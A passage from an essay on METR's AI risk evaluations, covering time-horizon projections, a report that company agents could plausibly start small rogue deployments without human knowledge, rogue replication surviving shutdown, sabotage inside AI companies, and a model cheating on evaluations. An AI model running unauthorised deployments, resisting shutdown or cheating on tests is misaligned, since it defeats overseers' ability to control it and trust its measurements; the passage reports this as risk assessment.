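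Anthropic's models came much closer to the bound. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours almost three months before the end of the projection, and Mythos Preview exceeded the original bound. Whether Mythos Preview also exceeded the adjusted bound depends on how horizons are converted between suites. The enlarged suite lengthened Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by only 11%, and applying the same increase to the original bound would raise it to about 15 hours. METR also considers Mythos Preview's figure unreliable.

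None of this contradicts METR's November forecast, which used growth rates for OpenAI's models alone. But someone who took 13 hours 25 minutes as a limit on the whole field would have been wrong within six months. An AI takeover would be just as bad if it began at Anthropic, so a bound for one company gives limited reassurance about risk worldwide.

The results at Anthropic are also evidence about whether a horizon just under 20 hours is safe. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust.

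That is compatible with METR's earlier judgement, because rogue replication requires a system to survive attempts to shut it down. But it is much less reassuring than the November report, and METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Some dangers may require neither rogue replication nor a tenfold research speed-up. The November report gave sabotage inside AI companies as an example but left it out of its main assessment.

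### What METR argued in June 2026

METR no longer made this argument in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The report had no six-month projection and, because of the cheating, no robust time horizon to start one from. METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

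In November METR measured a model, found it on trend, and used the trend to estimate an upper limit on how capable later models might be. In June it used the trend to help judge a model it could not measure well. The June argument is weaker, because the trend would be misleading if the model had broken from it. The June conclusion was also narrower, since it covered GPT-5.6 Sol but not the models OpenAI might develop next.

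OpenAI again had the right to review and approve the report. The agreements for the *Frontier Risk Report* had given companies no such right over the public text, although a company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. METR called those terms a meaningful improvement that still fell short of robust accountability.

METR now proposes, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, that AI companies share information about misbehaviour by their internal agents, whether those agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up their own research. A time-horizon chart cannot supply this evidence.
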